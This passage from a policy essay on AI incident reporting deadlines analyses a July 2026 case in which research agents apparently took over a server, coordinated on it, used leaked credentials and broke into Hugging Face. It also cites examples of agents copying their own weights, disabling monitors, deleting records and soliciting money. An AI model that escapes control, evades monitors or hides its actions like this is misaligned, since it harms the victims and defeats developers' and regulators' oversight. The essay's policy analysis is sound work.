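A near miss often has no affected party, so the second step may not apply. The need to notify the regulator within 24 hours should depend on why nobody was hurt. If a monitor blocks an agent that is trying to copy its own weights, the safeguard worked, and the case can go into a quarterly summary. If the copying fails only because the disk is full, the developer was lucky and should follow the full order.

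The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and weak signals. Voluntary reporting suits cases where a safeguard held, but in other cases it relies on a developer to report a failure that nobody else is likely to discover. Nuclear operators are subject to a stricter rule. Ortega cites a US plant that notified the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown.

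Gomez and Machado would also alert other countries to a near miss if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers might share. For example, a new way for agents to switch off a widely used monitor would need an international alert, but a full disk would not.

### A threat that is still going on

If a model is still acting outside the developer's control, the developer should phone the affected parties and the regulator within the hour and send written notice later. Foreign authorities should also hear immediately about the events that Gomez and Machado single out, such as the theft of weights. One government can pass the message to the rest, so the developer needs to call only one.

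Staff should avoid discussing their plans where the agents might read them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's cloud systems for storing secrets and controlling access. An agent with such credentials might also be able to read internal messages. A printed phone list costs little and lets staff call each other instead.

Public warnings may need to come much earlier than day 15. For example, if a runaway agent is sending convincing requests for money, the recipients are the affected parties, and the developer can reach them only through a public announcement.

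### A flaw that publication would expose

An embargo should cover the method of attack without otherwise changing the order of notification. The developer can still tell the victim which accounts to close, tell the regulator that a model escaped, and tell the public that an incident happened. It should withhold the software's name only if the name would help attackers find the flaw before a fix is ready.

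The embargo also needs an end date. If the developer reports the flaw to the maker of the flawed product on 6 July and allows 30 days, the technical details become public on 5 August, or earlier if someone else starts exploiting the flaw. Without a date, a developer could cite the unfixed flaw for months to avoid explaining its own mistakes.

### A failure that a deployer sees first

Suppose a bank notices at 09:00 on Monday that its customer-service agent has been raising credit limits and deleting the records. The bank switches the agent off, saves its own logs and, at 10:00, sends the same message to the developer and the regulator. The developer's 24 hours should run from the arrival of that message, so its own notice is due by 10:00 on Tuesday. If the 24 hours started only when somebody opened the message, the developer could gain time by leaving it unread.

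Under the EU rules for high-risk systems, the deployer tells the provider first and the authorities afterwards. The order matters little if the deployer tells both immediately, but it matters more if the deployer waits for the provider's reply before telling the authorities. The provider may reply that its model can't be at fault, as the maker of the Therac-25 told hospitals about its machine. Under the draft EU guidance, a deployer that can't reach the provider should work with the authority to limit the harm, according to DLA Piper (2025).

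The bank may also be unable to tell where the incident happened, since its customers live in several countries. The law firm Freshfields explains that the deployer's business location then determines where the report goes. The developer should tell the bank whether other deployers have seen anything similar, because the bank cannot find this out itself.

### Leaks and false reports

The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that incident reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Short notices reduce the risk from leaks because they leave out logs, prompts and attack code, which officials can read on the developer's own computers. Someone who stole the 6 July notice suggested above would learn an embarrassing fact about OpenAI but would still have to work out how to attack the server.

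A false report could also get a model switched off. An attacker could impersonate the developer, or a rival could invent a failure. The regulator should call the developer on a number it already holds before it orders any action. The call takes a few minutes and also tests whether the developer answers its emergency phone.

### Too many reports

The five triggers leave out ordinary cheating inside a test, which is probably the largest category of misbehaviour. California says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If 80 such events happened in one year and each led to a notice, OpenAI would send the regulator about three notices every two weeks.

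Suppose six developers each send two notices a week, or 624 a year in total. At two hours each, reading them takes 1,248 hours, less than one person's working year. Answering the phone at night takes more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk open at all times takes at least five people, each working 35 hours.

AI tools could help sort the notices, but EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* warns that if an airline uses AI to process a pilot's report and the regulator then uses AI on the result, unusual details that matter may be lost. Serious accidents often involve unusual events, so regulators should require the original text alongside any summary. They should also have a person read every notice in which a model reached an outsider.

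### Fear of liability

Companies may keep quiet if a notice can be used to fine or sue them, so Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. A regulator that relies on one mandatory notice could instead promise not to fine a developer for anything it discloses truthfully and on time, while keeping heavy fines for late or false notices. The self-reporting model implies that this difference in penalties makes honest reporting cheaper for the developer.

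The promise should not extend to the victims' claims. A company whose servers an AI agent has damaged should be able to recover its costs whether or not the developer reported the failure promptly. Developers will therefore still have some reason to hide failures, which no reporting rule can entirely remove. American aviation law offers a partial solution by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits while letting lawyers use the factual record. An investigator of AI failures could work under the same rule, so that engineers can speculate openly about causes without helping the plaintiffs make their case.

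### Regulators who can't respond

The most serious objection is Arnold and Llerena's warning that reports are worth little if they sit in a state agency with limited authority. They expect the US federal government to lead on national security, and point out that some state laws restrict what states can share from developers' assessments of their internal AI use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* says a government recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. Few agencies have all of these for AI.

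A regulator can get technical expertise by signing agreements in advance with a national AI institute or an outside evaluator. Governments can also send reports about hacking to a cybersecurity agency and reports about pathogens to a health agency, as long as the developer has only one address to write to. Ortega would also let the agency examine the model and require changes at every relevant developer.

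Until governments build that capacity, the order should depend on it as little as possible. The developer should tell affected parties directly, and the test should stay off until someone can explain the failure, even if no official reads the notice. Even an unread notice creates a dated record, which makes it harder for the developer to claim later that it knew nothing.

### July 2026 under different deadlines

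The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Whether a reporting deadline would have given anyone time to prevent it depends on which event the deadline is counted from. The table counts calendar days from three possible start dates.

| Deadline | From 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to the agents | From 5 July, when responders found the compromised server | From 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face |
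|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28 June | 6 July | 21 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |
| 30 days | 27 July | 4 August | 19 August |

Six of the fifteen dates fall before the break-in. But a notice on any of those six would have helped only if the early event had counted as reportable and the recipient had acted in time.

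The first assumption is false under California's law, because the early events injured nobody and did not clearly meet the deception clause. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is doubtful that this extended to an internal server and a research model not on sale. Both early events would count under the five triggers above. On 27 June staff learned that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On 5 July they found an administrator account that nobody had authorised.

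The second assumption is harder to judge. A 24-hour notice counted from 5 July would have arrived on Monday 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted its tests. A regulator could have asked the company to wait. OpenAI would have replied, truthfully, that it had removed the shared password from new tests, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests agents could make. Many officials would have accepted that answer, but the agents then got out through a flaw those measures did not cover.

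A longer pause would have prevented the break-in only if staff had used the time to find out how the agents were coordinating. The on-call staff had seen the message board on 27 June, so an official might have prompted this by asking whether anyone had seen earlier signs. Under a rule to keep the test off until somebody explained the failure, staff would have faced the same question without an official.

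Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's staff had a 50% chance of treating the server's takeover as reportable, and that a notice on 6 July had a 30% chance of keeping the tests off for long enough. The chance of preventing the break-in would then be 15%. Clearer triggers that raised the first figure to 90% would bring the total to 27%. With odds like these, a short deadline can easily fail even when the notice arrives five days early.

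A 72-hour notice would have been due on Wednesday 8 July, after the restart and on the day the agents got online again. The regulator would have had three days to stop tests that were already running before the break-in began on Saturday 11 July. A five-day notice would have been due on Friday 10 July, and an office that closed for the weekend might not have opened it until Monday, the last day of the attack. A 15-day notice would have been due on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were already comparing evidence.

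Hugging Face might have made better use of a warning than a regulator could have. On 13 May an OpenAI agent used a leaked Hugging Face access token to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used six more tokens. If OpenAI had searched all its records on 5 July and called Hugging Face the next day, Hugging Face would have had four days to look for other leaked passwords. On 10 July an agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on the site, and agents later used exposed credentials in the attack.

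That scenario also generously assumes a broad investigation. OpenAI says the 26 May activity belonged to an unrelated research project and has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack. Staff who searched only the records of the hacking test would have missed the May activity. Hugging Face might also have cancelled the tokens it was told about and looked no further.

Counting from 27 June gives the regulator more time. The agents had taken control of the server the day before, and they kept installing their own programs on it until 4 July. A 24-hour notice would have been due on Sunday 28 June, 13 days before the break-in, and a five-day notice would still have left nine days. But the on-call staff had just decided that the test could continue, so they were unlikely to have described the event as an emergency. A regulator who trusted their judgement would have done nothing. A 15-day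 notice would have arrived on the second day of the attack, when Hugging Face might at least have learned sooner where to look for the attacker.

Counted from 20 July, every deadline falls too late to have prevented anything at Hugging Face. OpenAI also beat every deadline, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next. A 24-hour rule could still have helped the owners of the other accounts the agents had used. On 28 July, OpenAI was still promising to notify those owners. How much the rule would have helped depends on when OpenAI first identified them.

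A long deadline that starts early can therefore produce a notice before a short one that starts late. A 15-day deadline counted from the discovery of the compromised server ends on 20 July, a day before a 24-hour deadline counted from when OpenAI knew what its agents had done.
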